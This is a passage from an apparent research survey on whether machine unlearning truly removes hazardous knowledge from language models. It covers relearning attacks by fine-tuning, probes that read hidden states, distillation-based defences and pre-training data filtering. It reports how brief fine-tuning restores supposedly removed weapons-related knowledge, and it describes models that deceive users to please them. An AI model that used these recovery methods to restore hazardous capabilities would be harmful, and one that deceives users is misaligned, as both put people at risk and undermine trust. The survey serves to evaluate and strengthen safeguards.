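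The removed documents may also have taught the model something valuable. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* that if training on the forget set contributed to some ability, a model indistinguishable from a retrained one must lose that ability to the extent that the retrained model lacks it. If papers on dangerous viruses also made a model better at designing vaccines, the strong version would require the model to get worse at it.

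Yoon and colleagues accept this as what unlearning means. They would describe a method designed to keep the ability as suppression, editing or alignment, however useful it might be. By that standard, the task-based version doesn't define unlearning, but it still requires more than ordinary suppression because it covers adversaries who have the weights and can fine-tune them. For a developer worried about weapons, removing the ability to help with weapons while keeping the ability to help with vaccine research seems better than matching the control in everything.

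The task-based version is weak because its result depends on the choice of questions. If a bank of four-choice questions is divided equally among 20 dangerous agents, a control that guesses gets 25%. An unlearned model that guesses on 19 of the agents but has complete knowledge of the last one gets $0.95\times25\%+0.05\times100\%$, or 28.75%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, this model passes, even though a malicious user needs knowledge of only one agent.

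An evaluator can handle this example by applying the condition to each agent separately. That doesn't help if the bank omits an agent, or if a model fails on isolated facts but can still plan a whole procedure. The strong version covers these cases because the proof above works for any question that a distinguisher can ask and mark within its budget. It would therefore catch the model that knows about one agent, even if no evaluator had thought to ask about that agent.

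The strong version is a good target for someone designing a method, because a model that meets it also meets the task-based version for every set of questions. The task-based version is closer to what a developer should have to claim publicly, provided the developer specifies the questions.

### Could an empty model relearn quickly?

Relearning may not be evidence that knowledge survived. If a developer could remove every fact about a series of novels from a model, and nothing else, the model's remaining knowledge might still constrain what the missing facts could be. After relearning a few of them, the model could quickly infer the others, and a relearning test would wrongly indicate that the knowledge had never been removed.

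But if $R$ really gives no help with the held-out questions, the right answers can only come from the weights. Suppose the developer reverses the model's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, so that it scores 0%. A few corrections from $R$ teach it to swap its answers, and it scores 100%, while a control that was never exposed to the facts stays at about 50%. The weights held the facts in reversed form. More generally, if the pattern of what a model lacks is precise enough to restore the missing facts, the weights still store them.

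If a little fine-tuning restores the facts, a malicious user can do that fine-tuning too. A capable model might also notice what is missing and work out the answers itself. The developer therefore can't honestly offer the removal as protection, whether we call the material "absent" or "stored as a gap".

The objection still partly holds when the facts are related. An unlearned model may have lost a dangerous method but kept a general skill at reading virology papers, which it acquired from documents that the control never saw. It might then learn more from the same $R$ than the control does. Some of the gap would come from faster learning rather than recovered knowledge, but the task-based version would count all of it. This is a fair measure of what the model gives an attacker, but it doesn't show that every extra correct answer had survived in the weights.

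### Counting the help a simulator needs

Both versions give a yes or a no for a chosen tolerance, but a developer may want to know how much knowledge is left. The developer could report the advantage, but a similar measure proved unsatisfactory for zero-knowledge. Goldreich and Petrank report that Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff used it in the first version of their paper and dropped it because they found it inadequate. It measured knowledge by the statistical distance between the real view and the best simulation. Under that measure, a prover who reveals a complete secret half the time, and nothing otherwise, leaks at most one bit, the same score as a prover who only ever says whether a secret exists.

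The tolerance $\eta$ has the same fault. Suppose one model gives a complete recipe in half its replies, and another gives only the name of the recipe's inventor in half its replies. A distinguisher that sees a single reply can have an advantage of 0.5 in both cases, because the advantage measures how reliably it can tell a model from the one it is compared with, not how much the model knows.

Goldreich and Petrank instead measure how much help a simulator would need, and call the amount *knowledge complexity*. A zero-knowledge protocol has complexity zero because its simulator needs no help. In their oracle version, the simulator can ask a helper with unlimited knowledge yes-or-no questions, and each answer counts as one bit. The simulator must produce an output at least half the time, and those outputs must look like the real view. In the fraction version, the simulator gets no help, but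 only one run in $2^k$ has to look like the real view, and the complexity is $k$. They prove that the two measures differ by at most a few bits, which is some reason to trust them.

For example, if the prover in the protocol for isomorphic graphs runs 20 rounds in parallel, the simulator has to guess all 20 of the verifier's bits at once, and it succeeds about once in a million tries. This parallel version therefore has a knowledge complexity of at most 20 bits, even if it isn't zero-knowledge.

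They also consider giving the simulator a hint fixed in advance and counting its length. They argue against this measure because it can greatly overstate how much a conversation conveys. In one of their protocols the prover sends a single bit, yet no hint of reasonable length lets a simulator imitate it. The right bit depends on what the verifier asked, and a fixed hint can't cover every question.

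For an unlearned model, we could count the bits of help that a simulator with the control and $R$ needs to match the adversary's accuracy. This changes the original measure, which requires the whole view to look right. Take a test of 100 four-choice questions on which the unlearned model reaches 60% after relearning and the control reaches 30%. Suppose a helper gives the simulator the answers to 43 questions and the simulator uses the control for the other 57. On average, it gets $43+0.3\times57$, or about 60, right. Each answer takes two bits, so the help totals 86 bits. A more efficient scheme might need fewer, because the answers may be related, so 86 is an upper limit for this attack and this test.

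Goldreich and Petrank also define a version with auxiliary input, in which the simulator gets the same extra information as the verifier and only help beyond that information counts. Under this version, the count covers only what the unlearned model adds to what can be learned from $R$.

The number of bits still doesn't measure danger. An exact temperature might take only ten bits and be the one thing a competent chemist was missing, while thousands of bits about the history of a weapons programme could be harmless. A low count is reassuring only if the questions cover the steps that hold people back.

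### How long a control takes to catch up

Documents and computing time are easier to measure than bits. Suppose the unlearned model reaches 60% after fine-tuning on 100 documents, and the control needs 5,000 to reach the same level. The control needs 4,900 more documents, or 50 times as many. We can call this extra data or compute the control's *catch-up budget*. In the task-based version, the catch-up budget is the extra resources the simulator needs to do as well as the adversary.

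If $R$ doesn't contain the missing facts, more computing time may never close the gap, and the control will need documents from outside $R$. Counting these documents measures the same kind of help as knowledge complexity does, but in a more practical unit than bits. The documents should be ones that a real attacker could find.

Researchers already use similar measures. Hsu and colleagues mention relearning time, along with accuracy and membership inference, as a test of unlearning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports O'Brien and colleagues' finding that a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on filtered data was ten times more robust to adversarial fine-tuning than models with the best safeguards added after training. This roughly compares how far the two kinds of model are from the hazardous knowledge.

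A model that relearns slowly may still have the knowledge. A developer could make a model resist all fine-tuning, for example by leaving its weights in a state where ordinary training steps break it. It would then relearn virology slowly even if all the virology were still there, and an attacker who found a better way to train it might recover everything at once. An evaluator can check for this by fine-tuning both models on a harmless subject that neither has studied. If the unlearned model is also slow to learn that subject, its slow relearning of virology is weak evidence that it has forgotten the virology.

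The absolute cost of restoring the knowledge matters as well as the ratio. If an attacker can restore it to an unlearned model for $10 and to the control for $1,000, the unlearning falls short of perfect removal by a factor of 100. But even perfect removal would only have raised the cost to $1,000, which a determined attacker could easily pay.

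## What happens when unlearned models are briefly fine-tuned

Researchers first tested relearning by fine-tuning a model on the same texts it was supposed to have forgotten. The knowledge usually came back quickly, but any model could have learned it from those texts. In 2024, researchers began to use fine-tuning data that couldn't supply the answers. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that models that had supposedly lost hazardous knowledge regained most of the score they had lost after brief fine-tuning on unrelated text.

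It would be better to compare the unlearned model with a control model that has had the same fine-tuning, for the reasons given earlier. Most published experiments measure only how far the unlearned model moves back towards the original, because a control is expensive to train. Careful experimenters compensate by choosing fine-tuning data that contains no information about the test.

### Facts that cannot teach one another

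Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin with a definition of removal. Take a question with two plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0,$$

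where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the organization had been founded in 1949, the training texts would have said so, and the original weights would have been slightly different. After complete removal, the weights have the same probability distribution in both cases. Nobody who examines them, even with unlimited time, can then do better than guess the date. This is the perfect grade of indistinguishability, applied to a single fact.

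Deeb and Roger estimate this with the held-out-fact test introduced earlier, because measuring it directly would mean training many models on each version of history. They fine-tune the model on four fifths of the facts, called $T$, and test it on the remaining fifth, called $V$. Learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos became King of Spain. If fine-tuning on the first fact makes the model better at the second, the fine-tuning has probably only undone a general tendency to answer such questions badly.

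In the main experiments, $T$ had 628 facts and $V$ had 157. One dataset consisted of dates of twentieth-century events. Another used questions from MMLU, grouped so that $T$ and $V$ covered different subjects. A third used the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP, which Deeb and Roger cut from 3,260 to 785 by removing questions that tested a skill or were too similar to another question. They applied the unlearning methods to plain sentences but tested the models with four-choice questions, so a method couldn't succeed merely by disrupting one format.

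They tried three methods on Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights. The first was RMU. The second, gradient difference, trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well. The third trains the model on false answers. They adjusted the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by no more than 5%.

RMU and gradient difference lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts considerably, and false answers lowered it less. After fine-tuning on $T$, accuracy on $V$ returned almost to its original level for all three. Deeb and Roger summarise this as a recovery rate:

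$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after fine-tuning}} .$$

The recovery rate after fine-tuning was above 88% for every method on all three collections. Fine-tuning also recovered most of the accuracy lost in the version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had released with RMU already applied.

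The recovery rate measures how closely a model returns to the original's accuracy, but it isn't corrected for guessing. If the original gets 60% right after fine-tuning, a model that knew nothing would still get 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 53%, which is about four fifths of the way from guessing to the original. The 88% therefore slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, though the conclusion hardly changes.

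These three collections had no control model. A control might beat guessing on some of the WMDP questions, for example by general reasoning about computers. Accuracy on the date questions recovered just as fully, though, and general reasoning is unlikely to explain that because the wrong options are only a few years from the right one.

Stronger unlearning didn't help much either. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the dates until accuracy on knowledge the model was meant to keep had dropped to 25%. Fine-tuning on $T$ still restored high accuracy on the dates in $V$.

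To check that the test could find well-hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew contained them. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birth years of invented people, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half, while training the model to keep answering about other invented people. Accuracy fell to 35% on the targeted birth years, against 82% on the others. After fine-tuning on some of the targeted birth years, accuracy on the rest of them rose to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden birth years in a model that still gives others correctly.

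The test can still miss knowledge that remains in the model. Deeb and Roger point out that an unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that recovering some facts wouldn't help recover the others. The test could miss knowledge hidden behind a password in much the same way. It also can't cover a skill such as programming, because practice on one problem teaches a model something about the next.

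### The corrected birthdays

Deeb and Roger used invented birthdays in the main experiment too, because randomly generated facts are certain to be independent. This time they trained and unlearned the model without freezing half of it. In the first version of the paper, fine-tuning brought these facts back as well. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, they found that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they repaired the data, the recovery rate fell below 35% for gradient difference and false answers, but it was still high for RMU.

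As a control for the birthdays, Deeb and Roger also took a model that had never been taught any of them and fine-tuned it on $T$. Its best score on $V$ was 31.2%, slightly above guessing, perhaps because this was the best of many runs.

The original model can't score above 100%, so a recovery rate below 35% means an accuracy below 35%. The two successful methods therefore left models less than four percentage points above the control, which is within Deeb and Roger's 5.5-point margin of error. On this test, those models look much like ones that never had the facts. The experiment with frozen layers makes this more convincing, because the same kind of fine-tuning did recover birthdays when they were still in the weights.

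The success may not carry over to hazardous knowledge, which a model acquires during its original training. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added later by fine-tuning change the model only superficially and are easier to remove. If so, unlearning methods will look better than they are on benchmarks that use invented facts added this way. Deeb and Roger have only one dataset of this kind and leave how general the effect is to later work. Still, they recommend testing on knowledge from the original training, and a developer who wants to claim that a model has unlearned virology has good reason to do so.

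### Harmless text that brings back a name

Adding facts by fine-tuning does make it practical to run a control. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) use one in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* to study cases where a model regains forgotten content from text that doesn't contain it.

Their main experiment uses TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They took a version of Llama 2 that had learned the whole set and made it unlearn ten authors. They tested it by asking for those authors' full names, given details such as a place and date of birth. They compared two sets of fine-tuning data. One had other questions about the same authors, such as which prizes they had won. The other had questions about the full names of different authors, worded almost the same as the test questions.

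A common view had been that fine-tuning on the same topic does the most to bring forgotten content back. Here it was the shared wording that mattered. These are the percentages of forgotten names that each model produced in one set of measurements:

| Fine-tuning steps | Control, either set | Unlearned model, same authors | Unlearned model, same wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 23 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
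| 35 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 47 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

This comparison has a control, and the gap reaches 80 points. The test covers only ten forgotten authors, so each name counts for at least ten points, and the drop from 80% to 70% means little. But the fine-tuning data can't have supplied the names, since the control never produced any of them.

The control also settles a possible objection to the same-authors set, which is that it could give away a test answer. One of its entries states that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, and a test question asks for the full name of an author born there on a certain date. Neither model used the entry to answer the question.

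Yoon and colleagues explain the result by dividing each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name that follows. Every forgotten answer has a similar template, so unlearning makes the template very unlikely but affects the individual names less. Fine-tuning on other authors restores the template, and the model then produces the forgotten name after it.

When the researchers supplied the opening of the answer, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time, without any fine-tuning. So in this case, much of the unlearning had only stopped the model from starting its answer.

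To fix this, they reworded the questions in the forget set in many different ways before unlearning, so that no single template would absorb most of the change. After 50 steps of unlearning with the reworded questions, neither fine-tuning nor supplying the start of the answer brought back any of the names, matching the control's 0%. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, because it needed fewer steps to forget.

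It is less clear that rewording would work on knowledge from the original training. In the examples Deeb and Roger print from their forget sets, each fact already appears in three wordings ("Aidan Li was born in 1965", "In 1965, Aidan Li was born" and so on). The birthdays mostly stayed forgotten under two of the three methods, but the historical dates came back under all three. Varied wording may help with facts a model has just learned but do much less for older ones.

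Yoon and colleagues also looked at older knowledge, but without a control, by repeating experiments from an earlier benchmark called BLUR. BLUR's results had suggested that recovery depends on the topic of the fine-tuning data, but its datasets differed in size, so some models had received more training than others. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of steps for every dataset and recorded the best result, most of the difference disappeared. For a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored the knowledge about as well as passages about Harry did.

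Those experiments measured how closely the wording of an answer matched the original model's. Fine-tuning could raise that score by restoring fluent sentences, whether or not the facts return. In a further test on Harry Potter, GPT-4o graded the answers, and fine-tuning on questions about other fictional worlds sometimes raised the score above the original model's. Unlearning cannot have removed more knowledge than the original model had, so some of that gain must have another source, perhaps practice at answering questions in the expected style. A control would show how much of the gain did not come from recovered knowledge.

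### Why the changes are easy to reverse

Some evidence suggests that unlearning can lower a score with a fairly simple change. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced RMU's random direction with one associated with truthful answers. Zephyr's score on hazardous questions fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, while its score on one multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. They propose that a strong added signal obscures the model's access to the knowledge. That doesn't prove the knowledge survives, but it would explain why further training can sometimes uncover it.

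*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* gives a more detailed explanation, based on the directions in which a model's activations vary. The activations for every word in the forget set form a cloud of points in a space with thousands of dimensions. A few directions, the dominant components, account for most of the cloud's spread, and the many remaining directions, the minor components, account for little.

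In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning moved the activations mostly along the dominant components. A relearning attack then reversed these changes, often by more than 90%, but reversed much less of the change along the minor ones. The paper derives this from a simplified model of training. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along component $k$ and $T_r$ is the number of fine-tuning steps, then

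$$\text{fraction reversed along component }k\;\approx\;1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another, and an attack reverses 95% of the change along the first. According to the formula, it reverses only about 3% along the second.

The derivation assumes that the attacker's data has the same dominant components as the forget set. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that similarly worded questions produced similar activations and pushed the weights in similar directions. Nearly all text of one kind may share these components, in which case the attacker's data would have them even without containing the forgotten facts.

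The formula also suggests a defence, which the paper calls Minor Component Unlearning, or MCU. It removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that the method has to work on the others. The paper combines MCU with an earlier technique, CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), which removes dominant components from the weight updates. It applies both to RMU and to MLP Breaking, a method that trains parts of the network to produce outputs unrelated to their original ones. The results below are for cybersecurity questions from WMDP, using Deeb and Roger's design:

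| Method | After unlearning (%) | After relearning (%) | MMLU after unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

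The original model scored 57.6% on these questions and 65.1% on MMLU. RMU alone gave almost no lasting protection, because the model ended within three points of its original score. The last method in the table did far better and barely reduced general ability.

MCU by itself hardly helped RMU, which counts against the explanation. If changes along the dominant components were the whole problem, keeping those components out of the loss should have helped more. The paper acknowledges that the resulting weight updates may still affect the dominant components, and CIR acts on those updates directly. The explanation is plausible, but the combined results support it better than MCU's results alone.

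The experiment has no control, so it can't show whether a score of 31.6% means that the knowledge is gone. The formula also leaves some doubt, because even the minor component in the example would be 95% reversed after 100 times as many steps. The paper argues separately that an attacker's updates along minor components tend to cancel out, in which case longer training might not be enough to recover the knowledge. If that argument fails, the method has made the knowledge harder to recover but hasn't removed it.

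### When a damaged model looks resistant

A model can also fail to relearn because unlearning has damaged it. If it can no longer make sense of a biology question, it will score about 25% whatever knowledge it still contains. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, provide a way to look for such damage. TRIAGE doesn't test relearning, and they treat whether knowledge can be recovered as a separate question, but its results can help an evaluator interpret a low score after an attack.

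TRIAGE measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each of its weights. For a collection of texts $C$, it calculates how much a small change in each weight would affect the model's loss on each text, squares that, and averages over the texts. If $F_C(\theta)$ is the resulting list of numbers for the original weights and $F_C(\theta')$ the list after unlearning, the relative change is

$$\Delta(C)=\frac{\lVert F_C(\theta)-F_C(\theta')\rVert}{\lVert F_C(\theta)\rVert}.$$

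Ataee and Triantafillou calculate this for the forget set, for related texts that the model should keep, and for general text from Wikipedia. Ordinary biology, for example, is related to hazardous biology. They then sort each unlearned model into one of four classes:

| Class | What changed |
|---|---|
| No-op | Almost nothing, with every change below 1.5% |
| Partially localized | The forget set more than the related texts |
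| Collateral dominant | The related texts at least as much as the forget set |
| Globally destructive | General text at least 75% as much as the more affected of the other two |

For a model to count as globally destructive, the change on general text must also exceed 1%.

On Llama 3.1 8B and the WMDP texts, RMU changed sensitivity by 7.05% on the forget set, 6.04% on related texts and 0.24% on general text, so it counts as partially localized. A variant called Adaptive-RMU changed it by 6.43%, 6.62% and 0.50% respectively, so it counts as collateral dominant. The different labels are weak evidence that the methods differ, because the figures for related texts have a margin of error of more than a percentage point, enough to move either method into the other class.

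A second measurement, perplexity, is easier to interpret. It measures how badly a model predicts a text. RMU left perplexity unchanged on general text but raised it by a factor of about 100 on related texts and about 10,000 on the forget set. A control model trained on plenty of ordinary biology should not show this increase on related texts. A simple check of general ability could miss the damage.

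Across 12 methods, four models and three benchmarks, methods that produced similar forgetting often changed the models in very different ways, and the same method could fall into different classes on different models. A developer therefore can't rely on the label a method received on another model. TRIAGE compares each unlearned model only with the original, not with a control, so it can't show how large a change real forgetting would produce. Ataee and Triantafillou warn that a large change doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

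Heavy damage to a model doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed either. Deeb and Roger's strongest version of RMU badly damaged the model, but the dates were still recoverable. An evaluator who finds heavy damage and no relearning has learned little about whether the knowledge is there, and should repair the model's general ability before testing again.

### Training a model to resist the attack

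Some developers try to prevent relearning. Deeb and Roger examined a model protected with RepNoise, a method that adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material to leave less information for fine-tuning to recover. When they searched more widely for an effective way to fine-tune it, they reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the unprotected original. They report that a second method designed to resist relearning also failed against a different kind of fine-tuning, though both methods had stopped some attacks.

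More recently, Tang and Khanna (2026) tried to remove a behaviour instead of knowledge. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, they studied models that answer a question correctly when asked neutrally but agree with a false claim when told to please the user. Their method reduced this deception from 50–67% to 1.0–2.5% on two models with 32 billion weights each, but as few as ten fine-tuning steps on deceptive answers could restore most of it.

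Fine-tuning on deceptive answers could teach any model to deceive, so that result alone doesn't show that the old behaviour had survived. Tang and Khanna had no control model, but they did compare two groups of questions within the same model. The ten steps produced deception far more readily on questions where the original model had deceived than on questions where it had been honest. If the fine-tuning had simply taught deception, one would expect a similar rise on both. But the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, a model may deceive on questions where its knowledge is shaky, and those would be the easiest ones on which to mislead it again.

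They then tried hardening the model against this attack. At each step of training, a program simulates the attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the model would still answer honestly after it. This takes about ten times as much computation per step. The hardened model withstood the ten-step attack, but it became worse at using legitimate instructions and other information in its prompt.

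The training simulated 16-step attacks, so it had already prepared the model for the ten-step attack it withstood. An attacker with the weights can fine-tune for as long as their budget allows and can try other kinds of fine-tuning. For hazardous knowledge, a developer would need to measure the control's catch-up budget under attacks that the training did not simulate.

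## Models built without the knowledge

A relearning attack may work so quickly because it starts from weights that once held the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this by making two models that behaved alike, only one of which had ever learned the material, and fine-tuning both. The two models then learned the material at very different speeds.

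### Same outputs, different weights

The experiments used skills that are easy to separate. In one, the knowledge to remove was Korean. A model with 100 million weights learned English and Korean from about a billion tokens of each, and a control of the same design learned from only the English. In another, the knowledge to remove was multiplication and division. A model with 300 million weights learned all four operations of arithmetic, mixed with English text, while its control learned only addition and subtraction.

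They then used distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to copy the predictions of another, the teacher. If the teacher gives the next token $w$ the probability $p(w)$ and the student gives it $q(w)$, the student's penalty is

$$\sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)},$$

which is zero only when the two agree on every token. The control was the teacher for two students. One student began as the fully trained model, Korean included, and the other began with random weights. Both practised on English and Korean text, so they also had to copy the control's poor predictions on Korean. The penalty fell almost to zero for both students, which means that on text of this kind they behaved like a model that had never learned Korean.

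Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the control and both students on Korean for 500 steps, about eight million tokens. They tried ten learning rates, from one millionth to one thousandth, and recorded the best result an attacker could have had at each point. The student that began as the trained model relearned Korean quickly, while the one that began with random weights took about as long as the control. The same happened with multiplication and division, and at every learning rate.

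The student that relearned quickly had also trained for longer in total, which could have made it faster at learning anything. Training all three models on a third language, new to each of them, would help test this. If the longer training doesn't account for its speed, the natural explanation is that its weights still held much of what it had known about Korean, even though none of that showed in its predictions.

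So a program that can imitate a model's outputs can't necessarily imitate its weights. The strong version of the definition for hazardous knowledge requires a simulator that can produce the unlearned model's weights from the control. For the student with random starting weights, the distillation run is nearly such a simulator, because it needs only the control, random numbers and text. If the text contained nothing hazardous, the student would meet the definition exactly. Here the text included Korean, although the student was trained to match the control's predictions rather than the actual next words. The other student started from weights that no one could produce from the control.

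Matching outputs may be enough for a developer who gives users only black-box access and keeps the weights secure. Even then, the match covers only the kind of text used in the distillation. The penalty is an average, so it could stay close to zero even if the model behaved differently after one rare password.

### An unlearned model as the teacher

A developer who already had a control could release it, so Lee and colleagues tried unlearned models as teachers, which take much less compute to make. They used gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to give every possible next token equal probability on text from the forget set. They then distilled each unlearned model into a fresh student, using as many training steps as the original model had needed.

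All the students relearned more slowly than their teachers, and some took nearly as long as the control. The RMU student did worst on arithmetic because it copied a worse teacher. Before distillation, the RMU model got 62% of additions and subtractions right and 6.8% of multiplications and divisions, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt model.

No simulator argument supports these results, because the teacher is derived from the model that had learned Korean, and its predictions could still reveal some of what that model learned. MaxEnt seems fairly safe. It raised the average loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about one in 240,000, roughly the same as guessing at random among the tokenizer's 256,000 tokens. Gradient difference raised the loss above 30, so the model gave the right token a far lower probability than random guessing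 would. It may simply have given all Korean characters a very low probability. But if it did this to the right token in particular, a student could learn which token was right from its low probability. The students of gradient difference also resisted relearning, so this didn't happen to any great extent, but a developer should check for it before relying on the method.

### Partial damage at a lower price

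Training a fresh student costs about as much as training the original model. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues propose UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model instead of starting again and then repairs it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to start training a new network. With $\alpha=0.6$, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value before the noise goes in. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1$, nothing of the old model remains. The unlearned model, undamaged, then acts as the teacher until the student recovers 95% of its performance on the retained skill.

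They score robustness from 0, for a model that relearns as fully as the unlearned one, to 1, for a model that relearns as little as the control. Suppose that after the same attack the unlearned model gets 80% of multiplications right, the control 20% and the repaired student 35%. The student is 45 points below the unlearned model and the control is 60 points below it, so the student's robustness score is 45/60, or 0.75.

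Damaging the model more gave more protection but made the repair take longer. For Korean, protection rose at a roughly constant rate as repair time increased, and even $\alpha=0.2$ helped noticeably. For arithmetic, $\alpha$ had to be at least 0.55. The size of the noise mattered much less than the amount of shrinkage. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the control's resistance with 60–80% of the compute needed for retraining. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas training a control requires finding everything in the forget set.

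The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with two billion weights, and attacked it in several different ways. UNDO made MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to relearning on the WMDP questions, but it lowered the MMLU score by about five points, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They had used only $\alpha=0.25$, because more damage was beyond their means to repair:

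| Damage ($\alpha$) | MMLU after repair (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 25 |

The last score is what random guessing would get. In the small experiments, repairing damage of 0.6 took between 20% and 35% of the original training data. Gemma's developers had trained it on two trillion tokens, and Lee and colleagues had the budget for only 300 million, or 0.015%. They expect that a large developer could do the repair properly. That is plausible, since developers often distil their models anyway to make them cheaper to run, but these figures don't show that UNDO removes virology from a large model.

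### Information that the last layer ignores

A model can hold knowledge that has no effect on its predictions. The last step of a language model shows one way this can happen. The earlier layers produce a list of numbers $R$, the hidden state. The final layer turns $R$ into a score for each token, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so $(1, 3, 0)$ and $(3, 5, 2)$ give the same probabilities. If moving $R$ in some direction raises every score by the same amount, the model can store a fact along that direction without affecting its output.

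Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, turn this into a theorem. Let $S$ be the sensitive fact, $C$ the prompt and the words so far, and $Z$ the next token. Take a direction in which a step of length 1 changes all the scores equally, give or take $\varepsilon$. Let $\mu_S$ be the average position of $R$ along this direction for a given fact, and $\tau^2$ the variance of the random scatter around it. Then, with $I$ for mutual information,

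$$I(S;R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\frac{\mathsf N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right),\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

$\mathsf N$ is the entropy power, which equals the variance for a normal distribution. If $\mu_S$ is normal with variance 9 and $\tau^2=1$, the hidden state holds at least 1.66 bits about the fact. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the output reveals at most 0.0013 bits. This upper bound depends on $\varepsilon$, which belongs to the final layer. Since the lower bound for the hidden state depends only on the earlier layers, a developer can reduce the leak in the output to zero by changing the final layer, without changing the hidden state.

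Two problems weaken the theorem. It assumes that the scatter in $R$ is independent of the prompt, but in an ordinary model the prompt determines $R$ completely, so there is no independent scatter. The lower limit is also zero whenever the fact has a finite number of possible values, as in a four-choice question, because the entropy power is then zero. Neither problem affects the argument about equal scores, which shows that a model's output can reveal nothing about a fact that its hidden state still contains. But that argument doesn't show that any real unlearning method produces such a model.

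For that, Reisizadeh and colleagues rely on experiments in which they attach a new final layer to an intermediate layer of an unlearned model. They train only the new layer to produce answers from part of the forget set, then test it on the rest. One question, about a collection of news articles, was in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. With the new layer attached to layer 28, all three gave the right answer, 2005. The researchers found similar leaks on TOFU and WMDP.

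As evidence for RMU, Li and colleagues reported that linear probes did only slightly better than chance, but those probes had to choose among a few options. A layer that writes out its answer can use more of the hidden state, and RMU leaked a good deal under this test. An evaluator should also run the test on a control, because a trained probe may guess well or pick up facts that the two parts of the forget set share.

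Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a remedy called PARS, which trains the model against such probes at several layers at once. After a relearning attack on the news articles, verbatim recall was 61% lower with PARS than with a method designed to resist relearning, but recall of the facts was only 19% lower. So removing what these probes could find in the hidden states still left much of the factual knowledge recoverable by fine-tuning, which can change every layer, while a probe reads from only one.

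### Filtering the data before training

These difficulties all come from starting with a model that has the knowledge. A developer can avoid them by removing the hazardous documents before training. If the filter finds every such document, the training run is the simulator, and the model it produces is the control. The strong definition then holds with a tolerance of zero, and no one needs a relearning test to establish it.

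O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this on models with 6.9 billion weights. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory methods, from 15,231 papers in the WMDP forget set. Their filter flags any document that contains at least two of these terms. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, can then check the flagged documents and release those it classifies as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

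The researchers trained each model on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. The stronger filter discarded every suspect document in both stages. The weaker filter used the classifier in the second stage. To make the models comparable, the researchers replaced the discarded text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

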